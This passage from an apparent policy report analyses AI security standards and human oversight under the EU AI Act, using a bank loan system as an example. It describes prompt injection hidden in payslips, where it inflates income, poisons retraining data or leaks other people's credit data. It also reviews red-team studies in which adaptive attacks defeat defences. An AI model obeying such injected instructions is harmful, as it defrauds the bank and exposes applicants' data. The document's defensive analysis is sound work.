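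Everything after that works as designed. The scoring model correctly calculates a low risk of default for someone who earns €5,200. The reviewer sees a recommendation to approve, with a sensible reason, and has less than two minutes to decide. If the reviewer agrees, the bank adds the decision to the data it uses to retrain the scoring model, so a successful injection can also poison a small part of that data.

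The draft's headings leave little room for prompt injection, probably too little for systems built on language models. Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not mention prompt injection, so the draft has no separate set of headings for it. It presumably belongs under 10.6, a single heading for all threats related to generative AI, and the next clause begins only a page later.

### Why filters are not enough

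Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from what the user typed, so that the database never treats the user's text as a command. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives everything as one stream of text.

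Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The Record quotes an NCSC example close to the loan case, in which a CV contains hidden text instructing a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted component that an outsider tricks into using its powers for them. Programmers can usually fix this weakness in conventional software, but the agency calls language models "inherently confusable".

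A filter that looks for injected instructions faces the same problem as the model, because harmless documents often contain instructions too, such as a payslip note to report errors within 30 days. To test detectors, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. They took most of the injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, so these attacks are already in circulation.

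OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model in this test, but it wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. At that rate, the bank would hold up at least 140 honest applications a day. A small detector that the team trained on the pairs wrongly flagged 1.35 to 7.4 per cent, depending on the format. But attacks are rare. If 50 of the bank's 250,000 applications a year contained a hidden instruction, a detector that caught all 50 would still raise about 3,400 false alarms at the lowest rate, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real. A detector trained on payslips might do better, because payslips are more uniform than web pages.

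A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. When Chen and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, the models sometimes followed the injected instructions. In 74 per cent of those cases, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked separately. A provider should therefore not treat a model's detection score as evidence that it resists attacks.

### What happens when attackers adapt

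Developers often test defences on a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can change their approach when an attempt fails. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Of four filters that screen inputs, the best let 71 per cent of the attacks through.

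Newer models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. They first used injections exactly as they had appeared on websites, then had other models rewrite each failed attack, for up to 64 attempts.

| Defence or model | Source | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add instructions to the prompt | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
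| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | Chen and colleagues | 0.6% | 95% |

Kimi K2 looked slightly safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against fixed attacks, but it was about three times as vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A buyer who compared only the results for fixed attacks would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

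*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that defences for agents that browse the web by looking at the screen did no better, with adapted attacks compromising the agents about 92 per cent of the time on average. Training on more attacks does not reliably help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that such training left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

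An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is repeated often enough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model's final answer did not reveal it, so a person who read only that answer would have noticed nothing wrong. The success rates were probably higher than they would be in practice, because the contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would.

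In the strongest recent test, from Google DeepMind, Kurakin and colleagues had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts to make a model take an action unrelated to its user's request. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios, while Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models each did so in one. The results depended heavily on which model ran the attack. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the attacker was the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 87 when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. A good result this year may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will resist next year's attackers.

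The test was deliberately hard. The team had switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the unwanted actions were harmless, so the models would not have refused them as dangerous. The results still weaken the case for having the bank read payslips with an open-weight model. Such a model protects the bank from a supplier's unannounced changes, but almost any determined applicant may be able to manipulate it. Closed models are not necessarily better, since Gemini 3.6 Flash also resisted the attacks in only one scenario.

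A defence that stops only some attacks can still be worth having. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests one for medical AI systems on 100 exam questions. Attackers who could rewrite their text up to five times succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent of cases with the defence, compared with 54 to 84 per cent without it. If the bank could halve successful injections, it would avoid 25 of the 50 bad loans estimated earlier, each costing €8,000, and save about €200,000 a year, though it would still have to plan for the other 25.

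The bank also has an advantage over the providers in these experiments, because an applicant can't easily make 64 attempts and watch how the model responds to each. The bank should preserve this advantage by limiting repeat applications and keeping the model's raw reasoning private. In the DeepMind test, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attacker in all 100 scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, but in only 92 when the attacker could read it. The bank can still explain its decisions to applicants without revealing the raw reasoning. However, attackers may practise elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

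### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Since some injections will succeed, the bank has to limit the damage they can do. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 allows a system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", a principle known as least privilege, and requires a risk assessment of those permissions.

Suppose another instruction hidden in a payslip tells the bank's system to look up 500 strangers at the credit bureau and copy their debts into a letter to the applicant. This could cause a serious data breach if the system can query the bureau about anyone and send letters. The attack fails, even if the model follows the instruction, when the system can query only the person named in the current application and can't send anything, since the only personal data it could leak would be the attacker's own.

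The limit has to be in ordinary software outside the model. A system prompt instruction to look up only the current applicant is just more text, which an injection can override. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, both advise treating prompt instructions as suggestions and denying every permission by default. AWS sells services for managing permissions, but the evidence supports its advice. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from systems with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

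That result applies best to secrets the filter can recognise. A false income of €5,200 looks like any other income, and least privilege can't stop the model from reporting it because reporting the applicant's income is the model's job. Such attacks also succeed more often. Chen and colleagues found that adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41 per cent of tasks when the aim was to change the answer, and in 8 per cent when the aim was to make the agent change something, such as a file or a setting. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 per cent.

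The bank therefore needs a second source for any number that decides a loan. It could compare the reported income with salary payments into the applicant's account. It could also have conventional software read an image of the payslip and send any mismatch to a reviewer. A line invisible to people should not appear in the image. Neither check depends on recognising an attack, so rewording the instruction would not help the applicant.

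ETSI's rule also has a gap, because it ties permissions to functionality and the supplier defines the functionality. A supplier could advertise an assistant that "handles all your office work" and claim that it needs access to every mailbox and file. An assessor should ask what each permission is for and what would happen if an attacker controlled it. Granting permissions for one task at a time is also safer. Some researchers want to go further by making an agent's access depend on the risk of each action, as in *RATION* (2026), although adaptive attackers found ways around that system too. Another option is to require a person to approve the riskiest actions.

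If the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC suggests that a language model may not be suitable for the system. A bank that could not verify incomes independently would do better to have people type them in.

### Whether forbidden use belongs in a security standard

Many security specialists would leave forbidden use to legislators and providers' content policies. Engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to decide what people may ask a chatbot, and countries disagree about it. A system often can't distinguish a forbidden purpose from a permitted one, since a bank's fraud investigator and a fraudster might both ask what makes a fake payslip convincing. The European draft's definition of cybersecurity concerns third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses, not customers who ask a question and get an answer.

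These are good reasons to keep lists of forbidden content out of security standards. They are weaker reasons to ignore forbidden use altogether, because most of the same controls serve both purposes:

| Control | Against forbidden use | Against hostile takeover | Force in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps reviewers out of files they don't need | Keeps outsiders away from the model and its data | shall |
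| Rate limits | Slow down mass copying or mass fraud | Leave attackers fewer attempts | shall, as an example for APIs offered to customers |
| Least privilege | Limits which actions a user can order | Limits what a fooled model can do | shall |
| Logs | Show who misused the system | Help trace the source of an attack | shall; analysing them, should |
| Output checks | Block recognisable forbidden content | Block leaked secrets | No specific provision |
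| Removing dangerous training material | Leaves the model less able to help | Little effect | No specific provision |
| Notice of prohibited uses | Informs honest users | No effect | should |

If a company designs these controls only to stop outsiders, they can easily miss misuse by its own users. For example, the company might log network connections but not which files each employee opens. Designing the controls to catch misuse from the start is usually cheaper than adding this later.

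Least privilege barely affects the most common kinds of misuse, because a chatbot that can't send emails or open files can still write a scam letter. Extending security monitoring to everything users write would intrude on their privacy, and a standard that required it without limits could do more harm than the misuse it prevented.

Ideally, the law and the provider would decide what is forbidden, and the standard would require the provider to act on that decision. ETSI could make 5.1.4-5 a requirement and add that the provider must record which control enforces each ban, or state openly that none does. An assessor could check this record without judging whether the ban is wise, and a buyer would learn which bans no control enforces.

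## Testing security and assessing conformity

Once the Frankfurt bank has its controls in place, it has to find out whether they work and be able to show others that they do. Conformity assessment means checking, by the maker or an outside body, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Part of the evidence comes from security tests, in which someone deliberately attacks the system and records what happens. A bank can test extensively and still do badly in an assessment, for instance because nobody recorded which version of the model the testers attacked.

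### The order of an assessment

An assessor normally examines the documents first, then how the provider built the system, then the test results, and finally the system in operation. Annex VI of the AI Act sets out a similar procedure for providers assessing their own high-risk systems. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and checks that the development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation.

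The order is useful because each stage gives the assessor something to check at the next. Suppose the bank's documents state that reviewers can open only the applications assigned to them. The assessor checks whether the access rules in the software match, then logs in as a reviewer and tries to open someone else's file. The attempt might fail only because the bank fixed the rules last week, so the assessor also searches three months of logs for reviewers who opened files not assigned to them. Finding none in the logs would not be enough on its own to show that the restriction works, since perhaps no reviewer tried to open such a file.

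Clause 12 of the draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has separate headings for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. An assessor can trace one threat, such as instructions hidden in payslips, through the documentation under every heading. If the test report omits that threat, the assessor has found a gap without attacking the system.

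A bank that buys its AI system may have trouble at the second stage. ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to keep an audit trail of their system design but only recommends that they make the documentation available to system operators (5.2.4-1). The bank's contract should give it access to this documentation. Otherwise, an assessor who sees only test results can't tell whether the system passed because it is well built or because the tests were easy.

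### Five kinds of security test

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 lists the kinds of test a provider has to consider. Only its headings are public, so the examples below are ways the bank could apply them, not instructions from the draft.

| Type of test | What the testers could try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Add 200 false "repaid" labels to a copy of the training data and retrain | Scores for one employer jump and nobody notices |
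| Adversarial | Alter payslips and application forms | The system reports an income that differs from the printed one |
| Confidentiality | Question the system until it reveals past borrowers, its instructions or how its model works | The testers recover any of these |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Search for weaknesses in the model's design or configuration | An applicant with impossible data gets a good score |
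| Composite and red-team | Combine methods to get a loan for an invented person | The system recommends the loan |

A red team pursues an attacker's goal instead of working through a list of attacks. It can find failures that the other tests miss because those tests examine one part of the system at a time. For example, a reviewer's stolen password and a slightly biased model may each be tolerable alone, but together they let a fraudster approve loans and train the next version of the model to approve more.

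Clause 11 has no heading for prompt injection. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, such as noise added to a picture. This does not fit an instruction to double someone's income well, but the draft's wider definition of model evasion would cover it. The bank should include prompt injection in both its adversarial and red-team tests and say so in the test plan, so that neither team assumes the other has tested for it.

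The results of adversarial testing are hard to interpret unless the report states what the attacker was assumed to know. An outsider who knows only the application form will find fewer weaknesses than a former employee who remembers the system prompt. The cautious choice is to tell the testers everything except passwords and keys. Security engineers have long preferred to assume that attackers know how a system works, because such secrets tend to get out.

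Testers also need a way to decide whether an attack worked. An ETSI report on security testing of AI calls this a test oracle, according to *certification and evaluation*, a web page from KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. The oracle for the payslips is simple, since a program can compare the income the system reports with the income the testers printed. An oracle for the explanation on the reviewer's screen is much harder to write, because the explanation can be accurate in every detail and still mislead. The ETSI report defines a pass as a test that has detected no vulnerability, and it treats when to stop testing as a separate decision with its own criteria. Companies often treat the two as one decision and stop when the budget runs out.

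EN 304 223 requires testing but doesn't list the attacks to try or define a good enough result. Developers must test everything they release "as part of a security assessment process" (5.2.5-1), and system operators must test before deployment (5.2.5-2). The standard only recommends sharing the findings with the system operator (5.2.5-3) and checking whether outputs let someone reconstruct the training data (5.2.5-4), which is the core of a confidentiality test. Read literally, the testing provisions would let a developer release a model despite terrible test results.

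### What an assessor can check in EN 304 223

ETSI's companion document on evaluating conformity, TS 104 216, is meant to help with this. In January 2026, however, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, described it as still in development. A buyer who wants to name TS 104 216 in a contract should first confirm that ETSI has published it and check which version.

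ETSI's standard for connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks, offers a precedent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, that standard also states outcomes and leaves manufacturers to choose the means, and a second document, TS 103 701, sets out how to assess conformance. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says that this makes test results comparable. But assessing conformance under TS 104 216 is harder, because the device standard aims at elementary attacks on basic weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, which a tester can check by trying the obvious ones.

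The provisions of EN 304 223 differ greatly in how far two assessors would agree about them. Some require a thing that either exists or doesn't, such as published hashes. Others require something an assessor can ask the company to demonstrate, such as a recovery plan. A third group depends on words like "proportionate", "appropriate" or "thorough", and there the assessor has to use judgement. An assessor might record one of each like this, with invented findings:

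| | Hashes | Recovery plan | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 5.2.4-1.2 | 5.2.2-5 | 5.2.1-4.2 |
| Requirement | Release hashes for model components shared with others | Create, test and maintain a plan | Put "proportionate protections" in place |
| Organisation | Supplier of the language model | The bank | The bank |
| Evidence | Published hash; the file the bank received | Written plan; no record of an exercise | Access list, encryption settings, risk analysis |
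| Check | Computed the file's hash and compared the two | Asked staff to restore a clean model | Compared the safeguards with the harm a leak would cause |
| Finding | Met | Not met: the bank had never tested the plan | Met, with a reservation: 14 people have access and 5 need it |
| Would another assessor agree? | Yes | Very probably | Perhaps not |

A second assessor could reasonably fail the bank on the loan records, because nine unnecessary accounts are nine more passwords to steal. The provision doesn't specify what the protection should be proportionate to. It could be the harm to borrowers, the value of the data to a thief or the cost of the safeguards, and these can lead to different verdicts. The assessor should write down the comparison as well as the verdict, so that a reader who disagrees can see where.

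Many provisions mix fact and judgment. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4), but assessors may disagree about whether the policy is "clear and accessible". The hardest case is 5.1.2-2, which requires companies to design and implement systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current language model withstands all such attacks, so a strict assessor would have to fail every system built on one, while a lenient assessor could pass any system with a filter. TS 104 216 would help most by settling what "withstand" means.

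### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose the testers send the loan system 300 payslips with hidden instructions and every attack fails. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were above 1 per cent, all 300 attacks would fail in fewer than one in twenty such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

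| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes this still allows in 100,000 hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often people attack. If 50 applications a year contain hidden instructions, the bank can expect at most one to succeed every two years, a small loss at €8,000 a loan. If a public chatbot that passed the same test receives 100,000 hostile inputs a month, 1,000 of them could succeed. A general standard can't sensibly set the same number of test attempts for both.

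The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. If the 300 payslips contain ten tricks, each in 30 wordings, and all the wordings of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made about ten attempts, and the upper bound rises to 26 per cent. A buyer should ask how many different methods the testers used, as well as how many attempts they made.

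Even 300 truly independent attempts are a poor test of security against an attacker who adapts. If there are 10,000 ways to word the instruction and 20 of them work, the average success rate is 0.2 per cent, well within the bound, and a random sample of 300 has a better than even chance of missing all 20. But the bound applies only to an attacker who chooses wordings at random. Someone who learns from each failure, or who reads the answer on a criminals' forum, will find one of the 20 and use it every time, with a success rate of 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 show how large the difference between random and adaptive attackers can be.

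A better unit is therefore the whole attack campaign. The bank could hire several teams, tell them how the defences work and give each team two weeks to obtain one bad loan. If 30 teams all failed, the upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed would be 9.5 per cent. This bound is more relevant than the 1 per cent figure, although it is much higher. Few banks would pay for 60 weeks of expert work. AI attackers are cheaper, but the bank would have to replace them whenever stronger ones came out. Neither kind of test gives firm evidence about attackers more skilled than the ones the bank used.

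### Setting the pass mark

prEN 18282 has a heading for acceptance criteria, 11.9, but the contents list suggests that these are short. The headings for exploitation testing, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and the start of clause 12 all fall on page 39, which hardly leaves room for pass marks for credit scoring, border control and medical devices. Providers will probably have to choose most of the numbers themselves, and the assessor will have to judge the choice.

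The bank should set its criteria before the test, because afterwards it could make almost any result look acceptable. For example, it could give testers who know the system prompt ten working days and 500 invented applications. The system would fail if it recommended more than two loans to applicants whose real income is too low, or if it revealed any personal data about another applicant. The limit on leaks is stricter because the bank can't undo a leak, whereas it can absorb the loss from a bad loan.

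These criteria count harmful results rather than instructions the model followed. If the model accepts a false income, it does no damage as long as the system catches the error by comparing the figure with the applicant's bank account. A test of the model alone would miss this safeguard. When the system fails, the bank should fix it and run the whole test again with new applications, because repeating only the failed cases would not show whether the fix works on others.

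### Who does the assessing

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Smith explains that most such systems can use this procedure, called internal control, under Annex VI, while the Annex VII procedure for biometric identification involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised. The notified body examines the quality management documents, monitors the approved system and assesses proposed changes to it. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, so the delay to EN 18282 could force some of them to pay for a notified body. The bank's credit system falls under internal control either way.

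| Form | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider has looked at every requirement and accepts responsibility for the answers | That someone without an interest in the result would agree |
| Certified management system | The organisation has responsibilities, records and audits, and follows them | That a particular model resists attack |
| Outside product test | A particular version resisted particular attackers for a stated time | That later versions will, or that the company would respond well to a breach |

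Self-assessment relies on the bank's own engineers, who know where the weak points are and can repeat their checks every month at little cost. But they also want the system to go live, and they are likely to overlook in the test what they overlooked in the design. Giving the tests to a team that didn't build the system helps with both problems, although the two teams still share an employer. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers providers some support in its *conformity assessment guideline*, which is not legally binding and is meant for use until the harmonised standards are ready.

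Companies can already have their AI management systems certified. According to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the British company Accelleo, which supplies AI to the defence sector, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in May after an audit of its AI governance. A defence ministry can take this as a sign that the company has defined who is responsible for what, but it would still have to commission its own attack on the product to test its security.

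Examples of certification to EN 304 223 are hard to find, as would be expected if the assessment method was unfinished at the start of the year. prEN 18282 is a draft, so nobody can be certified to it, although an online catalogue entry for it carries sponsored listings of certification bodies under an invitation to "get certified".

Outside testing of products is only beginning. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI launched schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management, and links them to growing demand for independent testing. None of these three areas is specifically about resistance to attack. A model can perform very well on ordinary questions and still follow the first hidden instruction in its input, so a buyer should ask whether the testers tried to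 break the system.

It is also unclear who is qualified to do this work. EN 304 223 recommends independent testers, but the only qualification it specifies is skills "relevant to their AI systems". *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the British science and technology department (DSIT), devotes one chapter to the challenges of building a trusted market for outside assurance and another to possible interventions. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models should be, and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Until these questions are settled, the bank should judge a tester by its previous reports and pay it the same fee whatever the result.

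### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the version tested. prEN 18282 has a heading for "life cycle triggers" (11.2), the events after which a provider has to test again, but the public part doesn't list them. EN 304 223 requires testing before deployment and recommends treating a major update as a new version, with a new round of security tests (5.4.1-2). It doesn't define "major", which matters because even a small change, such as one new sentence in a language model's system prompt, may undo a defence.

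The bank can avoid arguing about how big a change is by deciding in advance which tests each kind of change requires. After each monthly retraining of the scoring model, it would repeat the poisoning test. A new system prompt would require the adversarial and confidentiality tests, and a new version of the language model would require every test. If the system gained a new power, such as sending letters to applicants, the red team should test it again, because the most useful attack may have changed. The bank should also run a test when a new method of attack is published, even if nothing in the bank has changed.

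Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The bank should therefore describe its monthly retraining in the documentation for the first assessment, with limits on how far the scores may move. Otherwise, each retraining could lead to a dispute over whether a new assessment is required.

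In January, ETSI (2026) announced a method for continuous assessment because it considers audits at a single point in time no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. Under ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the provider first selects the requirements that apply, then identifies the relevant qualities and risks and turns them into measurable requirements with metrics. Software collects evidence during development and operation, and the system's conformity status changes with the results. The provider can use the method for self-assessment, third-party assessment or certification. One worked example is an assistant for support tickets that must not leak personal data.

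ETSI is right about audits of the bank's system, since a yearly audit would cover only one of twelve versions of the scoring model. Continuous measurement would work very well for comparing old and new scores and for checking hashes and access logs. It works badly for red teaming, because software can measure only what someone has already defined as a metric, and a good attacker looks for weaknesses the metrics miss. A year of passed checks could also make people less willing to pay for a proper attack. The bank could use continuous checks to decide when to call the testers in early, and still call them in at least once a year even if every check passes.

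## Designing human oversight into the system

Security tests measure how hard a system is to manipulate, but they don't stop the Frankfurt bank's system from misjudging an honest applicant, and some attacks will succeed regardless of the results. Someone at the bank has to be able to notice a bad recommendation and intervene in time. That depends partly on training, but first on how the provider builds the system, because even an excellent reviewer can't overrule a recommendation if the software doesn't let them enter a different decision.

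### What Article 14 demands

The EU AI Act's *Human Oversight* article, Article 14, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The bank could therefore hardly justify weak protection against hidden instructions by pointing to its four reviewers. The article lists five abilities that the provider must give the people in charge of oversight:

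| Ability | What it could mean in the loan system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Reviewers know that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and can see when rejections rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen asks for the reviewer's own view before showing the recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which income the system used and where it found the figure |
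| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reviewers can enter a different decision, and the bank's other software follows it |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A button sends all new applications to people |

Providers have to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can comply and still sell its system to a bank whose reviewers approve every recommendation without checking it. According to the German electrical engineering association VDE, the deployer's own duties include carrying out the oversight measures and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. A deployer can suspend a system safely only if the provider has built a safe way to halt it.

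Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The override button is a built-in measure, and a limit on how many applications each reviewer handles is a measure for the deployer. The Frankfurt bank has to do both jobs because it is both provider and deployer.

AESIA (2025), in its non-binding guide to Article 14, suggests ways to provide these abilities. To help people interpret outputs, it recommends showing what would have changed the result, for example that the system would have recommended approval if the applicant's monthly debts had been €300 lower. It also recommends tailoring explanations to the audience. In its example of a system that grants social aid, officials need to see how accurate and consistent the predictions are, while a family needs to know why the system refused its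 application.

AESIA proposes countering automation bias with a "forced error mode", which tests whether people notice when the system is wrong. The bank's software would have to withdraw each planted error before any decision takes effect, so that it never reaches a real applicant. It would also have to keep the planted cases out of the data the bank uses to retrain its scoring model.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a police database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, which removes the safeguard in some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

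### When ETSI makes oversight compulsory

EN 304 223 covers many systems that Article 14 does not, including ordinary chatbots. It only recommends building in capabilities for human oversight ("should", provision 5.1.4-1). But it requires technical measures for oversight where oversight is a risk control, meaning a safeguard the company relies on to reduce a risk ("shall", 5.1.4-3).

The company's own risk analysis therefore determines what ETSI requires. If the bank's analysis assumes that reviewers catch half of the hidden instructions that get past its filter, the bank must give the reviewers what they need to do so, such as an image of the payslip next to the income the system extracted. If the analysis doesn't mention the reviewers, 5.1.4-3 doesn't apply, but the bank then can't lower its expected losses to account for the attacks they catch.

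This rule is sensible because it stops a company from claiming credit for a human check that its system doesn't support. An assessor could ask which system function makes each human check in the risk analysis possible. If the system is high-risk, the bank gains nothing by leaving the reviewers out of the analysis, because Article 14 still applies.

### The European and international drafts

The European standard on oversight began as part of a larger one. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, describes a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, numbered prEN 18229-1. AESIA was still referring readers to that draft in December 2025. In March 2026, ISS registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the German project for Part 3 began on 29 May with only human oversight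 in its title. Part 1 had gone to public enquiry the day before as a standard on logging alone.

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the Part 3 draft, is dated 30 July, twelve weeks after the cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry. Splitting the text let the committee send out the logging rules without waiting for agreement on oversight. But reviewers depend on logs to see what a system has done, so a provider now has to coordinate its work under the two parts.

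The timetable is also tight. CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date for Part 1, the *AI trustworthiness framework*. If Part 1 took three months to gain legal effect, as EN 18286 did, providers of credit-scoring systems would have about three months left before their duties apply on 2 December. Part 1 also relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, whose expected publication date in the catalogue is two weeks later. Part 3 entered its enquiry two months after Part 1 and will probably be published later still, so the bank will have to start from Article 14 and the drafts.

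ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is the international counterpart. It covers human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life cycle and applies to every kind of organisation. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and BSI lists no later version in its catalogue. Like ISO/IEC 27090, it offers guidance rather than requirements.

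### Controllability and safe states

ISO/IEC 42105 extends an earlier specification, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), which describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Under TS 8200, a controllable system must be able to show its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

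The loan system could fail either condition. If the credit bureau's service is down but the screen still shows an ordinary recommendation, the reviewer can't see the system's real state. If the payment software releases the money before it receives the reviewer's rejection, the reviewer can see the problem but can't change the outcome.

Under TS 8200, a "controller" can be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a program. A system can therefore be controllable without a person overseeing it. A buyer should treat a supplier's claim that a system is controllable as evidence that oversight is possible, and ask who oversees it.

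TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system can be safe when it isn't working, and it can be unsafe even when it works as specified. For example, if a hidden instruction doubles an applicant's income figure, the scoring model still meets its specification, but the bank makes a bad loan.

The specification's example of a safe failure is less convincing. An AI system wrongly predicts that an applicant won't repay and blocks the loan, which ISO/IEC says need not mean the system is in an unsafe state. That is true for the bank, which has lent no money, but a wrongful rejection harms the applicant in a way that oversight of credit scoring should prevent. If the bank followed this reasoning, it might program its stop button to reject every application. A better safe state would be to hold the applications, pass them to people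 or to the fallback model, and tell applicants to expect a delay.

Switching a system off can be dangerous. One of AESIA's examples is an insulin pump that sets the dose for a patient with diabetes. If a faulty sensor gives the pump wrong readings, continuing could cause an overdose, but a patient who depends on a steady supply can't go without insulin for long either. A safer halt might return the pump to a fixed dose that a doctor set in advance and sound an alarm. The provider has to design this fallback before the pump goes on sale, because nobody will have time during an emergency.

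TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe. A bank that followed this would treat a lack of reports from its monitoring software as an alarm, whereas many systems treat it as a sign that nothing is wrong. TS 8200 also warns that developers of deep-learning systems can't identify every possible state in advance, so the bank can't test its stop button in every situation the model might encounter. This is a strong reason to build a stop button that doesn't depend on the model.

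### From risk scenario to oversight measure

DIN publishes the contents list of prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. The list gives the order of the design work. Clause 5.2 has headings for identifying risk scenarios, setting a reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting measures. Clause 5.3 divides the measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The full text must be bought, so the examples here show how the bank could use the headings.

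| Risk scenario | When the harm becomes hard to undo | Measure | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly rejects an honest applicant | After some weeks, when a planned purchase falls through | Retrospective review of a sample of rejections every week | Reverse the rejection |
| A hidden instruction doubles an applicant's income | When the money leaves the bank | Alert when the income doesn't match salary payments | Override the approval |
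| The credit bureau sends corrupted data about everyone | After a few dozen decisions | Continuous monitoring of the rejection rate | Move the system to a safe state |

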